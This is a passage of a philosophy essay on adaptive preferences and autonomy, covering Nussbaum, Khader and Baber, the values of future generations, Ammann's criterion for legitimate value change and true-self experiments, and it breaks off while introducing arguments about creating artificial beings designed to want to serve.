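In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some preferences are bad guides to social policy because of their content. Her best-known example is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. As Nussbaum describes her, Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot, which a wife had to put up with because she depended on men and had left her own family for her husband's home. She did not think of it as a violation of her rights. Eventually she left, and by the time Nussbaum wrote about her, she had firm views about bodily integrity and spent much of her time helping other battered women go to the police.

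Someone who measures welfare by preferences could count only what people would want if they were, for example, well informed, free of fear and traditional hierarchy, and had a sense of their own worth. Nussbaum thinks such corrections help only to the extent that they produce preferences for things worth wanting. Her example is a set of educational videos that SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made to show women more of their options. If the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, or that they were made to be physically abused, nobody would have called the result progress. She argues that we approve of the real videos because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good.

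A defender of the repaired measure might reply that the imaginary videos would misinform women, which is fair if the videos gave false information about how women live elsewhere. But nobody can show that women were not made for abuse without taking a view of their worth. Requiring a woman to have a sense of her own dignity also relies on such a view, as do thick conditions of self-respect.

Nussbaum then concludes that reflecting on a preference does not necessarily make it more reliable, which proceduralists would reject. On her view, a society deciding what it owes its members should count a woman's wish to be able to earn her living, even if that wish is habitual and unexamined, but not a wish to go without that ability, even if she has thought about it for years.

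### What the list is for

In Nussbaum's vocabulary, a functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability is a real opportunity to do or be it. Her ten central capabilities are life of a normal length; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; living with concern for animals and nature; play; and control over one's political and material environment. A just society brings everyone to at least a minimum level of each.

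Nussbaum justifies the list by asking people to test their considered moral judgements against their idea of a flourishing life, and to revise both until they agree. She hopes that people from different cultures and religions will then reach an overlapping consensus, accepting the same list for different reasons. For example, a Catholic might want everyone to be able to read so that they can study scripture, while an atheist might want this so that people can question what scripture says.

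The reasoning may be circular. As *What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out, only people with reliable preferences help draw up the list, but their preferences seem to count as reliable only if they value what is on it. Nussbaum can point to Vasanti, whose support for bodily integrity comes from experience of life with and without it. But fairness would require Nussbaum to give the same weight to people who had gained an opportunity and found that it didn't matter to them.

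Elizabeth Barnes raises a similar objection on behalf of disabled people. If a physical disability means lacking a central capability such as bodily health, Nussbaum must dismiss disabled people's reports that they are flourishing and treat their contentment as a way of coping with tragedy. The 2015 paper agrees that dismissing these reports on that ground would be insulting, but denies that every disability takes away a capability.

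Nussbaum makes capability the political goal because she thinks governments should not enforce functionings. A woman who fasts may be as undernourished as a woman who is starving, but only the first could eat. A celibate monk can see the value of having the opportunity for a sexual life and still not use it. Nussbaum would not interfere with either the monk or the woman who fasts. A person may act on her own bad preferences, but those preferences do not determine what she or anyone else is entitled to.

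The contented slave cannot quit, so his arrangement removes the capabilities themselves. A state that follows Nussbaum would refuse to enforce it, whether or not his choice to serve was autonomous. The deferential wife in Garnett's version, by contrast, has all the opportunities she needs and doesn't use them. Nussbaum may think that the wife's preferences are bad for her, but Nussbaum's political theory offers her nothing beyond those opportunities.

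The distinction between having an opportunity and using it is less useful if deprivation has taught someone that an opportunity is not for her. Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, described in Robeyns's LibreTexts chapter, found that even among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did so. Burchardt considers this an injustice, which a government would miss if it treated every teenager's departure as a free choice.

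### Khader's three clauses

Khader, who also opposes relational theories of autonomy, wants a definition that development workers can use to decide when to get involved. In a book published in 2011, she calls the preferences that should concern them inappropriately adaptive. A preference is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that were unfavourable to her basic flourishing.
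3. We expect that better conditions would make a difference to it.

Under the first clause, the preference is a problem because it harms the person who has it. The clause covers only basic flourishing, so a preference for going hungry might qualify but a taste for bad novels does not. The second clause connects the preference with deprivation. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because she doesn't want to portray the people who hold it as mere victims.

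The third clause exempts people who would want the same thing anyway. A hermit who starves himself as a spiritual discipline may be ruining his health, but if he would have chosen this even after a comfortable upbringing, his preference is not inappropriately adaptive. None of the clauses requires the person to be irrational or unaware of how her preference changed, or to have once wanted something better. The girl who eats less than her brothers can therefore meet all three clauses.

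Khader denies that these preferences show a lack of autonomy. According to a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers three procedural theories and finds each implausible, unsuitable for development work or morally objectionable. She rejects substantive theories because they would encourage practitioners to get people to abandon their values. Khader also argues that deprived people fail to want what is good for them, or to feel entitled to it, in some respects but not others. A woman might eat last at every meal but secretly save money for her daughter's school fees. An aid worker who had decided that this woman could not govern herself would probably overlook the savings, which are a good place to start helping her.

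The reviewer complains that Khader draws a conclusion about what people are like from premises about how it would be good to treat them. The complaint is sound, and it resembles Daventry's defence of Stoljar. But Khader's definition does not depend on that conclusion. Its three clauses do not settle whether a preference is the woman's own, so an aid worker can use the definition without answering that question.

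Khader calls her method deliberative perfectionism. A practitioner begins with a vague idea of what people need to flourish, and suspects that some group's preferences are inconsistent with it. The practitioner then talks to the group's members to find out how the preferences affect their lives. Together they work out what flourishing would mean for them and what needs to change, which may be their circumstances rather than their preferences.

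These conversations are supposed to catch three mistakes:

- **Psychologising the structural** is treating a choice as what someone really wants when she was making the best of bad options.
- **Misidentifying trade-offs** is treating flourishing as one thing that a person either pursues or neglects. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex because refusing would anger her husband and might cost her his income and her physical safety. She is sacrificing one part of her well-being for others.
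- **Confusing difference with deprivation** is failing to recognise an unfamiliar way of life as a good one.

Khader keeps her idea of flourishing minimal so that people with very different values can accept it. It can include adequate food, for example, without specifying what people should eat or who should cook it. She still needs an idea of flourishing because she thinks more choices or money do not always empower people. She criticises microcredit schemes, which make small loans to poor people, for counting a woman's new income as empowerment even when her husband becomes more violent because of it. The reviewer replies that the woman needs both the income and protection from the violence.

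### One life, three verdicts

The three theories apply differently to Vasanti's years with her husband. Elster would ask whether she had once hoped for a marriage without violence and lost that hope through an unconscious process. She seems to have expected violence as part of marriage, and she never deceived herself that it was harmless. Unless she had given up an earlier hope without noticing, she had no adaptive preference by Elster's test.

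Bodily integrity is on Nussbaum's list, so Vasanti is entitled to it even though she accepts a life without it, and Nussbaum doesn't need to know how that acceptance arose. Vasanti's society owes her laws against domestic violence, police who enforce them, and a way to live apart from her husband if she wants to.

Khader's first two clauses seem to apply as well, since Vasanti depended on the man who beat her. Her later campaigning is good evidence for the third. But Khader would first want to know what Vasanti preferred. If she stayed only because she expected to become homeless if she left, she was making the best of bad options, and a safe place to live might be all she needed. If she also believed that a husband was entitled to beat his wife, that belief might be inappropriately adaptive even though her decision to stay was sensible. A practitioner would have to talk to her to find out.

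### Baber's rational bargains

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that Vasanti's preferences were ordinary. She most wanted a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, and lastly destitution without beatings. She believed that only the second and third were available, and she chose the second. She was wrong about her options, because her own family took her back when she left, but given local custom she had good reason to expect that they wouldn't.

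Baber explains another of Nussbaum's examples in the same way. Jayamma hauled bricks at a kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion, but she did not protest. Nussbaum thought she did not see this as wrong. Baber thinks she would gladly have taken a better job but had sensibly decided not to waste energy being angry about something she couldn't change.

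The argument depends on a distinction between desire and preference. Baber thinks Elster and Nussbaum understand a desire as something a person feels, such as a craving. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. The fox stopped craving the grapes but preferred them all along, since he would have jumped for them as soon as they came within reach. Baber contrasts him with the hostages in the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, who grew attached to their captors and rejected help from officials. Their preferences did change, but Baber thinks such cases are rare.

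This is a good corrective to hasty diagnosis, and Khader makes much the same point when she warns about bad options. Baber also says that Nussbaum reports no change of heart among the women she describes, but Nussbaum writes that Vasanti did not always hold her present views about bodily integrity. Baber is right about Vasanti's ranking, since she never preferred being beaten to not being beaten. But her belief about whether her husband was wronging her did change, and a ranking of outcomes does not include that belief.

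Baber does discuss moral beliefs. In Nigeria, the share of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Research in several African countries found that education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. Baber suggests that many women who accept it are only reporting the local rules, and would choose differently if they knew about other ways of living. That may be true of many of them, but if learning new moral ideas counts as getting information, almost any change of mind can be redescribed as discovering what one preferred all along. Nussbaum's question about the videos then applies to Baber too, because we have to decide which moral ideas count as information and which as indoctrination.

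The two theories disagree most sharply about someone like the deferential wife, who would choose deference even if nothing required it. Baber allows that some fully informed women may prefer to live under rules that subordinate them, and she thinks they are better off if they can do so. A perfectionist can say that this life is bad for them even though it satisfies their preference.

It is uncertain how many people have adaptive preferences. Robeyns quotes David Clark's conclusion that evidence from development studies gives "only limited support" to the idea that adaptation is widespread. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey study, asked lay people about a woman who endures domestic violence. They often thought that she had adapted to it, but tended to see her attitude as rational, free and expressive of who she was. This combination is hard to understand on Elster's theory but fits easily with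 Khader's.

### Is adaptation the problem?

Dale Dorsey, in "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), argues that if we should discount an adaptive preference, the reason must be something other than its being adaptive. The example of the faded dream of singing opera supports his view. In a way, so does Nussbaum's approach, because she judges preferences by what is preferred, and a rich woman who starves herself to be fashionable may damage her health just as badly as a poor woman who eats last.

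Dorsey's argument makes Khader's second clause look unnecessary. Khader can defend it on practical grounds, since a practitioner who knows that a preference arose in bad conditions has a better idea of what might need changing and more reason to expect that the preference would change too. But she should not say that those conditions make the preference bad for the person.

The 2015 paper distinguishes two kinds of adaptive preference. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if the person formed it irrationally and it is a poor guide to her own interests. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what society owes her, even if it is rational and serves her well. One of Sen's widows might go hungry to feed her children because she cares more about them than about herself, or because she expects them to support her in old age. We can insist that she should have the same medical care as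 a man who complains more without calling her irrational.

The distinction makes capability theory seem much less insulting. It also makes the theory somewhat less perfectionist, because a health planner can ignore the widow's contentment without judging whether her life is going badly. This would help Nussbaum, who presents her list as a political doctrine that people with different ideas of the good can share. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, finds perfectionism in her account. A theory which implies that some citizens want the wrong things for themselves is hard to present as neutral among ideas of the good.

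In a later paper, "Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully" (2016), Terlazzo proposes an alternative that she calls indirectly substantive. It sets requirements for the options a person has, but not for which one she prefers. If her options are inadequate, the government should improve them, which it can do without declaring that what she now wants is bad. On this view, Vasanti's acceptance of her marriage could be adaptive if she had no decent alternative, while the deferential wife who freely chose deference from among many kinds of life does not have an adaptive preference.

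Terlazzo bases the proposal on an account of autonomy, which reconnects two ideas that Khader separates, but she looks for the defect in a woman's circumstances rather than her character. The proposal helps less when a woman has good options that she has learned not to consider. The trained wife, for example, knows about other kinds of marriage. Terlazzo could reply that the wife's options were inadequate when her parents were teaching her to defer. But small children never choose their moral education, so Terlazzo would need to explain what made the wife's inadequate without simply objecting to deference.

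### Paternalism and cultural imposition

Perfectionists invite the charge that they will run other people's lives. Nussbaum replies that she would give people opportunities and let them decide whether to use them. This rules out most coercion, but it does not make her policy neutral, because a government that spends money on one opportunity can't spend it on another, and it may fund an item on Nussbaum's list instead of something its citizens want more.

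Khader relies on deliberation instead. Practitioners and the people they want to help decide together on both the goal and the method, so nobody imposes either. That is a good answer if people can speak freely, but villagers may tell an aid worker who controls their funding what they think she wants to hear. Khader also assumes that people want to flourish once they have thought about it, though she admits that some do not and that they are difficult cases for her theory. Her reviewer suggests that she could justify intervening in such cases by arguing that people who accept oppression help to keep others oppressed. That argument may be right, but it would not justify changing a preference that harmed only the person who held it.

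The charge of cultural imposition is that no single account of flourishing applies everywhere, and that Khader would be spreading her own. She replies that hers is too vague and minimal to belong to any one culture, and that respectful discussion can find common ground. This is convincing about malnutrition, which people everywhere regard as bad, but less so about a wife who needs her husband's permission to travel. Khader warns practitioners against mistaking difference for deprivation, but here they disagree about which this is, and her account of flourishing is too vague to settle it. It would help to include local women who object to the practice in the discussion, since an outsider who hears only from its defenders may mistake their view for the whole culture's.

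The same vagueness affects what Khader can say about the deferential wife. She is healthy, comfortable and safe, so she meets any minimal standard of flourishing. If basic flourishing also requires equal standing in marriage, she falls short of it, but then a defender of traditional marriage could no longer accept Khader's standard. Leaving autonomy out of the definition therefore makes the dispute about subordination explicit but does not avoid it.

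### Does Khader bring back a counterfactual test?

Khader's third clause concerns what a person would want in different circumstances, so it resembles procedural tests of autonomy such as Christman's. If Khader relies on an imagined response, as Christman does, she may have brought a procedural test back into her theory.

Khader's test is not neutral, because it identifies better conditions as those that favour flourishing and so already contains a judgement about how people should live. Christman, by contrast, tries to describe good reflection without saying which values are good. Khader's test also can't show that a preference isn't someone's own, because nearly everyone has values they would not have formed in other conditions. A woman who became brave during a war might have remained timid in peacetime, but her courage is still her own.

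The third clause gives the person's hypothetical choice some authority over an outsider's view of her good. Hunger is as bad for the hermit as for anyone else, yet Khader exempts him because he would choose to go hungry even in good conditions. If only the quality of his life mattered, Khader would have no reason to exempt him. The most natural explanation is that his choice deserves respect because it does not depend on deprivation, which is close to what defenders of autonomy want to protect.

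Khader words the clause in two ways. The Notre Dame reviewer quotes a version in which we must believe that people "might be persuaded to transform" the preference after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. Robeyns quotes one in which we must think that the person would not have formed the preference in good conditions. The trained wife may not meet the first version, because perhaps no argument or change of surroundings would move her now. She very probably meets the second, if good conditions include parents who would have raised her as they would have raised a son.

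The first version therefore misses the most thorough training, as Christman's test does. The second covers it, but also covers preferences that no discussion will change, and Khader's method depends on discussion. The contented slave falls outside both versions because he chose his position knowingly and had decent alternatives. Khader can say that his life is bad for him, but on her definition his wish to live it is not an adaptive preference.

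## What the tests say about the values of later generations

Khader wants practitioners to talk with the people whose preferences worry them. Nobody can talk with people who will be born a century from now, but many of us care what they will value. A grandmother may hope that her descendants will keep her faith, and a conservationist may hope that people will go on loving forests. If they learn that later generations will not share these values, they may be tempted to say that those generations' new values could not really be their own. Philosophers can ask whether any successors' values are really their own. Successors here are those who come after the people judging them, whether human descendants or deliberately created beings.

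### Judging people who come later

Westlund can find out whether a woman is answerable by watching how she responds to criticism, but we have to guess about later generations because they cannot defend their values to us. Schmidt and Barrett (2023) point out in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that these generations also cannot yet promote their interests through politics or markets. We can imagine what people in 2150 would say if they reflected on their upbringing, but Quante's complaint about hypothetical reflection applies more strongly here. To predict their response, we have to assume some psychology, and we know ours much better than theirs. If we use ours, we will predict that whatever horrifies us would horrify them.

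Later generations start without settled values that someone could override, unlike Mele's philosopher Beth. Their values will come partly from their predecessors, who also decide what will be left for them to value. The political philosopher Brian Barry imagined descendants who happily walk on artificial turf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing overhead. Zwarthoed's *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* develops the case by supposing that earlier generations have wiped out every plant and animal, that machines do everything those organisms used to do for human survival, and that people are as satisfied as we are. We cannot appeal to their preferences to show that something has gone wrong, because what we left them shaped those preferences. Some evolutionary theorists would object that humans have an inborn love of living things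 and could never be so content, but Zwarthoed finds that the evidence so far supports inborn fears of plants and animals more than an inborn love of them.

The judge's own values are also at stake. Someone who loves forests and learns that nobody will love them in 2150 has a motive for deciding that the people of 2150 were misled, whereas someone who assesses Hill's deferential wife has little to lose whatever the verdict. If we decide that a neighbour's values are not her own and interfere with her, she can protest. But the same verdict about successors may lead us to try to shape them in advance, through what children learn or what we leave for them to live on, and they will not be able to object in time. Barry thought it "presumptuous – and unfair" to pre-empt their choices.

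### Three ways to come to love jazz

In 2023 Nora Ammann, who studies how AI systems might change what people value, proposed a criterion that does not require judging which values are good. She calls a change in values legitimate to the degree that the people undergoing it direct it themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it.

She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it so dull that he falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system begins showing them videos about its joys, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

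Ammann regards Daniel's change as largely legitimate and Elsa's as largely illegitimate. Daniel acted on what Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a reason based on a value the person does not yet fully grasp, and he could have given up at any point. Finley's case is in between. Finley did not set out to learn about jazz, a company's commercial interests shaped what they saw, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. But Finley kept much more control than Elsa. All three now love the same music, so the differences in legitimacy cannot depend on whether jazz is worth loving.

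On Ammann's account, as on Mele's, Elsa's later gratitude would not make her change legitimate. But Ammann also cares whether a person can turn back while the change is happening. One critic objected that some good changes cannot be interrupted, just as it may be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge. Becoming a parent, for example, often changes what people care about, and they cannot call it off once the child has arrived. Ammann agreed that the objection had force, but she was wary of approving a change on the ground that an idealised future self would endorse it, since nobody knows what such a self would accept. She could also reply that most parents direct the change by deciding to have a child.

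Ammann said she wanted to test her account against parenting and education, but it has difficulty with these cases. A four-year-old who learns to share does not direct the lessons and can't stop them. If a legitimate change requires much self-direction, nearly all early moral education is illegitimate. Killmister raises a similar objection to Mele.

The requirement that people be able to revise their values fits childhood better. People don't choose their first values, but they may be able to revise them at twenty, and their parents can make this easier or harder. On this reading, the problem with the deferential wife's training was that her parents, besides teaching her to defer, taught her that it is selfish to question deference.

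It is less clear how the criterion applies to a change that takes several generations. If people love forests and their grandchildren do not, there may be no individual whose values changed. We then have to decide whether to apply the criterion to how the society's values changed or to how each child acquired her values, and the results can differ.

### The servants and the gardeners

Suppose in one future society a tenth of the people are born into service. Servants' children go to the same good schools as everyone else, where they read history and philosophy, including the best arguments against hereditary service. Their parents teach them from infancy, through praise, stories and example, that serving a family well is an honourable life. At eighteen they join the household their parents serve. They eat well and have good doctors. A servant may not leave without the family's permission,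 and the courts send back anyone who tries, though hardly anyone does. The servants are glad of their position and can explain why.

In another society, people once loved wild forests as much as many of us do. They argued for sixty years about whether to keep the forests. Defenders had as much time and money as their opponents, and nobody punished them for speaking. In the end nearly everyone concluded that wild forests deserve no special protection and that gardens are more pleasant. They cleared most of the forests but kept a few for anyone who wanted to visit. Their grandchildren grew up with this view and find our love of wilderness quaint. We can call all of them, including the grandchildren, the gardeners.

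| Account | The servants' wish to serve | The gardeners' indifference to wild forests |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: wholehearted endorsement | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Christman: non-alienation | Autonomous, unless something distorts their reflection | Autonomous, with the same proviso |
| Mele: no compelled values | Autonomous if they could shed the value or support it with values of their own | Autonomous for those who argued; for the grandchildren, as for the servants |
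| Ammann: direction and correction | Weak legitimacy, since they can rethink service but cannot try another life | Strong for those who argued; for the grandchildren, it depends on whether they can still change their minds |
| Meyers and Westlund: reflective skill and answerability | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Garnett: no practical deference | Not fully autonomous if they treat the family's wishes as reasons in themselves | Autonomous |
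| Govier and Benson: self-trust and a sense of worth | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Hill and Wilson: respect for oneself as an equal | Not fully autonomous if they give their own rights or plans too little weight | Autonomous |
| Wolf: ability to recognise reasons | Depends on whether they can see the force of the case for equality | Depends on whether wild forests matter and, if so, whether they can see it |
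| Stoljar: no internalised oppressive norms | Not autonomous if the norm is false and they cannot see that | Autonomous, since the norm oppresses nobody |
| Oshana: actual control over one's life | Not autonomous, since the courts return them | Autonomous, if they have adequate options |
| Nussbaum and Khader: quality of life | No verdict on autonomy, but Nussbaum would let them leave | No verdict on autonomy, but Nussbaum would keep some access to nature |

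The servants often pass these tests, which readers who hate hereditary service will dislike. They pass because they are wholehearted, look back gratefully on their upbringing, and can answer their critics. A content-neutral test has to pass some values that the person applying it hates, because people can come to hold such values in the right way.

Such a test also has to fail some values that the judge likes. Mele's test, for example, may fail a belief in equality that childhood lessons have made unshakeable. Ammann accepts a similar consequence. She would not press a button that magically turned everyone against war unless people could back out, even though many of us would love the result.

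The case of the gardeners' grandchildren is harder than the table suggests. Their grandparents argued for sixty years, but a three-year-old learns that forests do not matter by watching adults, just as a servant's child learns that service is honourable. If we judge each person by how she acquired her own values, the open debate counts only for those who took part in it or could reopen it. People who approve of the gardeners because they changed their minds freely are approving of the society's history, which may have little bearing on whether a particular grandchild is autonomous.

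Ammann's criterion separates the grandchildren from the servants in one respect, because only the grandchildren can try the life they might be missing. Daniel had to go to concerts before he could find out whether he loved jazz. A grandchild who suspects that she is missing something can spend a month in one of the remaining forests, but a servant who suspects the same about an independent life can only read about it. If the gardeners had cleared every forest, the grandchildren would have lost this advantage.

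Garnett and Oshana both object to the servants' position. If the courts stopped returning runaways and servants could easily find other work, Oshana's objection would no longer apply, but Garnett's would still apply to any servant who went on deferring to the family.

### Seeing a true self in changes we approve of

To apply Christman's test to later generations, we have to judge what would distort their reflection and what they would repudiate. Experiments on a related judgement suggest that our own moral views will affect our answers.

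Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave 130 people short descriptions of imaginary men who had changed. Each participant read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four with no moral significance. The researchers reversed the changes for some participants, so one might read that a man who used to mistreat ethnic minorities now respects them, and another that he used to respect them and now mistreats them. Participants said whether the new behaviour came from the man's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of him, or from his "surface self", the things he had learned from society or other people. They chose the true self more often when he had improved.

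In a second experiment, with 201 people, the researchers used changes that liberals and conservatives disagree about. Each side was more likely to see a person's true self emerging when the person moved towards that side's values.

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. On average, participants traced 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. When they rated from 1 to 9 how true the person now was to their deepest self, they gave an average of 6.81 for good changes and 5.23 for bad ones. The effect was smaller than in the original study and did not appear in every story. When the story was about a boss, participants traced a change for the worse to the true self more often than a change for the better.

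The political effect was much larger than in the original study. Liberals gave an average rating of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as from sexism to egalitarianism, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion. Conservatives gave 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones. People were also somewhat more likely to see a true self in changes they thought fitted social norms.

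In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues used the design of the first experiment in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia, with 551 participants after excluding people who failed an attention check. In all four countries, people attributed good changes to the true self more than bad ones, and the size of this gap did not differ significantly between countries, though Americans attributed more good changes to the true self than the others did. The participants outside the United States came from universities, so the results may not hold for whole populations. In a separate American study, even the most misanthropic participants showed the tendency, giving improvements an average of 5.92 out of 9 and deteriorations 4.10.

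De Freitas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment about a nation in which some regions had good laws and others had bad ones. Participants tended to say that the good laws reflected the nation's true essence. A predecessor could easily judge her society's future the same way, treating the laws she likes as what her people really stand for and the others as lapses.

These participants were judging true selves, not autonomy, and had no philosophical test to apply. They traced more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so their disapproval influenced their answers without settling them. The experiments therefore do not show that Christman's or Mele's test is biased, but they do give someone who applies such a test to distant people a reason to distrust a verdict that suits her. A forest lover, for example, will probably see the gardeners' indifference as something society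 put into them, and would probably see a rebellion by the servants as an expression of their true selves.

A critic also can't rely on her impression of whether successors are happy or what they value. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* that observers' moral views affect those judgements, because of what observers believe about the true self. A critic who insists that the servants can't really be happy may only be expressing her disapproval of service.

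She can partly correct for this by imagining that the same process had produced the opposite value. If she calls sixty years of argument slow indoctrination, she should ask whether she would still say so if everyone had ended up loving forests. If she thinks the servants' parents brainwashed them with praise and stories, she should ask whether she would say the same of the parents who used praise and stories to teach equality. She may still find a relevant difference, such as a threat or a hidden fact. But if the only difference she can name is the value itself, she is no longer applying a neutral test.

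### When the judge's own norms are part of the test

A predecessor who follows Wolf or Stoljar can say openly that some norm is false, but she needs good reason to think so. A slave owner in 1850, for example, might learn that his great-great-grandchildren will believe in racial equality and be unable to take his defence of slavery seriously. If he applies Wolf's condition using his own beliefs, he will conclude that they have lost the ability to recognise a moral truth, just as we would say that he lacks it.

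Somebody can still be right, and we have better grounds for believing in equality than the slave owner had for rejecting it. He profited from his belief and could punish the people best placed to tell him what was wrong with it. But he may have felt as certain as we do, so our certainty doesn't show that we are right. Ammann cites John Stuart Mill's argument that people have so often been wrong about what is right and valuable that they should protect their ability to change their minds.

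The gardeners should worry a predecessor more than Stoljar's opponents worry her. Stoljar can hear her opponents' arguments and reply, but we have not heard the gardeners' arguments, while they spent sixty years on our case for the forests. If well-informed people who know both sides disagree with us, that is some evidence that we are mistaken, though much weaker evidence if a cult or an advertising campaign changed their minds. So a predecessor with a strongly substantive theory still has reason to care how successors came to their values, since a good process makes it more likely that the values are correct.

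The servants have heard both sides too, but their agreement counts for less because their masters benefit from it and a servant who changed her mind could not act on her new opinion. A predecessor can therefore be more confident that hereditary service is wrong than that the gardeners are wrong about forests.

### Exit, education and real options

Oshana's conditions give a predecessor reason to focus on institutions. Without knowing what the servants will value, she can oppose a law that returns runaways, and she can want jobs that would let the servants support themselves elsewhere and schools that teach children about other lives. Westeren (2025) takes a similar view of climate policy in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*. On this view, we can work out what kinds of options future people will need to be autonomous, even though we can't predict what they will think a good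 life is.

Counting options would not help because, in Zwarthoed's example, a generation might lose a rare bird, the golden-cheeked warbler, but gain a vaccine against colds, and so have as many options as before. Zwarthoed instead uses Joseph Raz's view that options must be varied enough for people to exercise the physical, emotional, imaginative and intellectual capacities that humans have an inborn drive to use. Zwarthoed draws on psychological research to argue that contact with living things develops these capacities in ways that nothing else does. If so, the people with plastic trees lack adequate options, however content they are. The gardeners still have gardens and some forests, so their options are probably adequate.

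This approach is not entirely neutral, because someone has to decide which capacities matter. The gardeners might reply that sport, music and pets exercise their capacities perfectly well. But the disagreement is now partly about psychology, so evidence could change people's minds whether or not they love forests.

Suppose every adult servant votes to keep the law that returns runaways. Their votes could be autonomous on most procedural tests, but they would give the next generation no more control over its life. Oshana's theory gives a predecessor reason to oppose the law even if the voters sincerely support it, since parents cannot consent to servitude for their children.

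A predecessor also has to consider that institutions outlast the people who design them. Schmidt and Barrett note that the United States Constitution still constrains what Americans can decide today. They suggest that, since we cannot foresee much, institutions that are good at improving themselves might serve us better than a blueprint for the distant future. Such institutions could, for example, experiment and learn from the results. This would give a whole society something like the ability to correct its course that Ammann wants for individuals. Schmidt and Barrett also mention the fear that future technology could keep a dictator in power, or fix the goals of an extremely powerful AI system, for a very long time. Successors might then be unable to correct even a mistake they could all see.

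A right to leave would not show that a servant's values are her own, because she could have that right and still admire obedience, as the freed slave does. But a predecessor can influence whether the servant has that right, and checking whether she has it takes much less insight into her mind than judging whether her values are her own.

### Scheffler's reason to care

Someone who loves forests will mind what happened to them even if the gardeners are free, well educated and entirely autonomous. Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) offers an explanation of this feeling that does not depend on any fault in the gardeners.

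Samuel Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most people would feel profound dismay, although the destruction would not shorten their lives and they would never experience it. They would be dismayed partly for the people they love and partly for the other things they care about, including institutions, practices and ways of life.

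Scheffler infers that our attitudes to what we value have a conservative side. On his view, valuing something involves believing it is valuable, being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, and seeing reasons to act on its behalf. He finds "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. We can act to preserve what we value while we live, but apart from arrangements such as wills and bequests, we can only hope that others will do so after we die.

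The gardeners' world is a much milder disaster than an asteroid strike, since humanity survives and only the forests and the love of them disappear. But the same attitude explains why a forest lover would regret it. She loves the forests and so wants them to last, and they are more likely to last if later generations love them too. She can give this reason without claiming that anyone manipulated the gardeners or that they lack some ability.

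Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, replies that people without this conservative outlook have equally strong reasons to want humanity to continue. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter can be distressed by what the last generation would suffer. If Cholbi is right, we do not need Scheffler's conservatism to explain why successors should exist. But someone concerned only with successors' experiences would give no special importance to what we love, and would be fully satisfied by gardeners who were happy without forests. Conservatism explains the further wish that successors keep some of our values.

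This wish has limited authority. The slave owner of 1850 also valued a way of life and wanted it to last, but his attachment did not justify it. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes believing that it is valuable, and that belief can be false. A predecessor who wants to persuade others that the forests should survive still has to explain what is good about them.

Her own attachments may also conflict. In later lectures Scheffler stressed that conservatism about value is compatible with change, because people also value creativity and the unpredictable ways of living it produces. Someone who loves both forests and free argument has reason to regret the gardeners' decision but be glad of how they reached it. She would betray one of her values if she protected the forests by making children unable to question their value. She could instead leave money to maintain a forest and write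 down why she loved it. The gardeners' grandchildren could still prefer their gardens after visiting the forest and reading what she wrote.

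## Beings created to want to serve

Someone who builds an artificial being might be able to decide what it will want. This possibility has led philosophers to discuss a purer version of the contented slave, a being that is glad to serve from the first moment of its existence and has never wanted anything else. Nobody forces it to stay, and nobody had to retrain an earlier self to make it willing.

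Philosophers in this debate assume that such a being would have moral status, meaning that it would matter morally for its own sake. If it had none, building it would raise no more questions about autonomy than building a dishwasher.

In papers published in 2007 and 2011, Steve Petersen argued that it is permissible to create artificial persons who want above all to serve us. He imagined making them with the Person-o-matic, a machine that produces an artificial person to any specification. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, identify two arguments in his defence. The first is that creating servants who enjoy their work adds joy to the world. The second is that the servants choose their lot autonomously if their wish to serve would survive good reasoning about their own long-term interests. Petersen compared the strength of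 this wish to that of hunger and thirst, which we did not choose either.

His appeal to reasoning is a content-neutral test. The servant also passes Frankfurt's test, because it serves wholeheartedly, and Christman's, because it would probably be grateful if it learned exactly how and why its makers gave it the wish to serve.

### Bales's willing servant

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating such a being would impair its autonomy. The paper first appeared as a working paper, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists it as forthcoming in *Philosophical Quarterly*. Bales calls a servant willing if it desires to serve and has no contrary desires. He makes six further stipulations:

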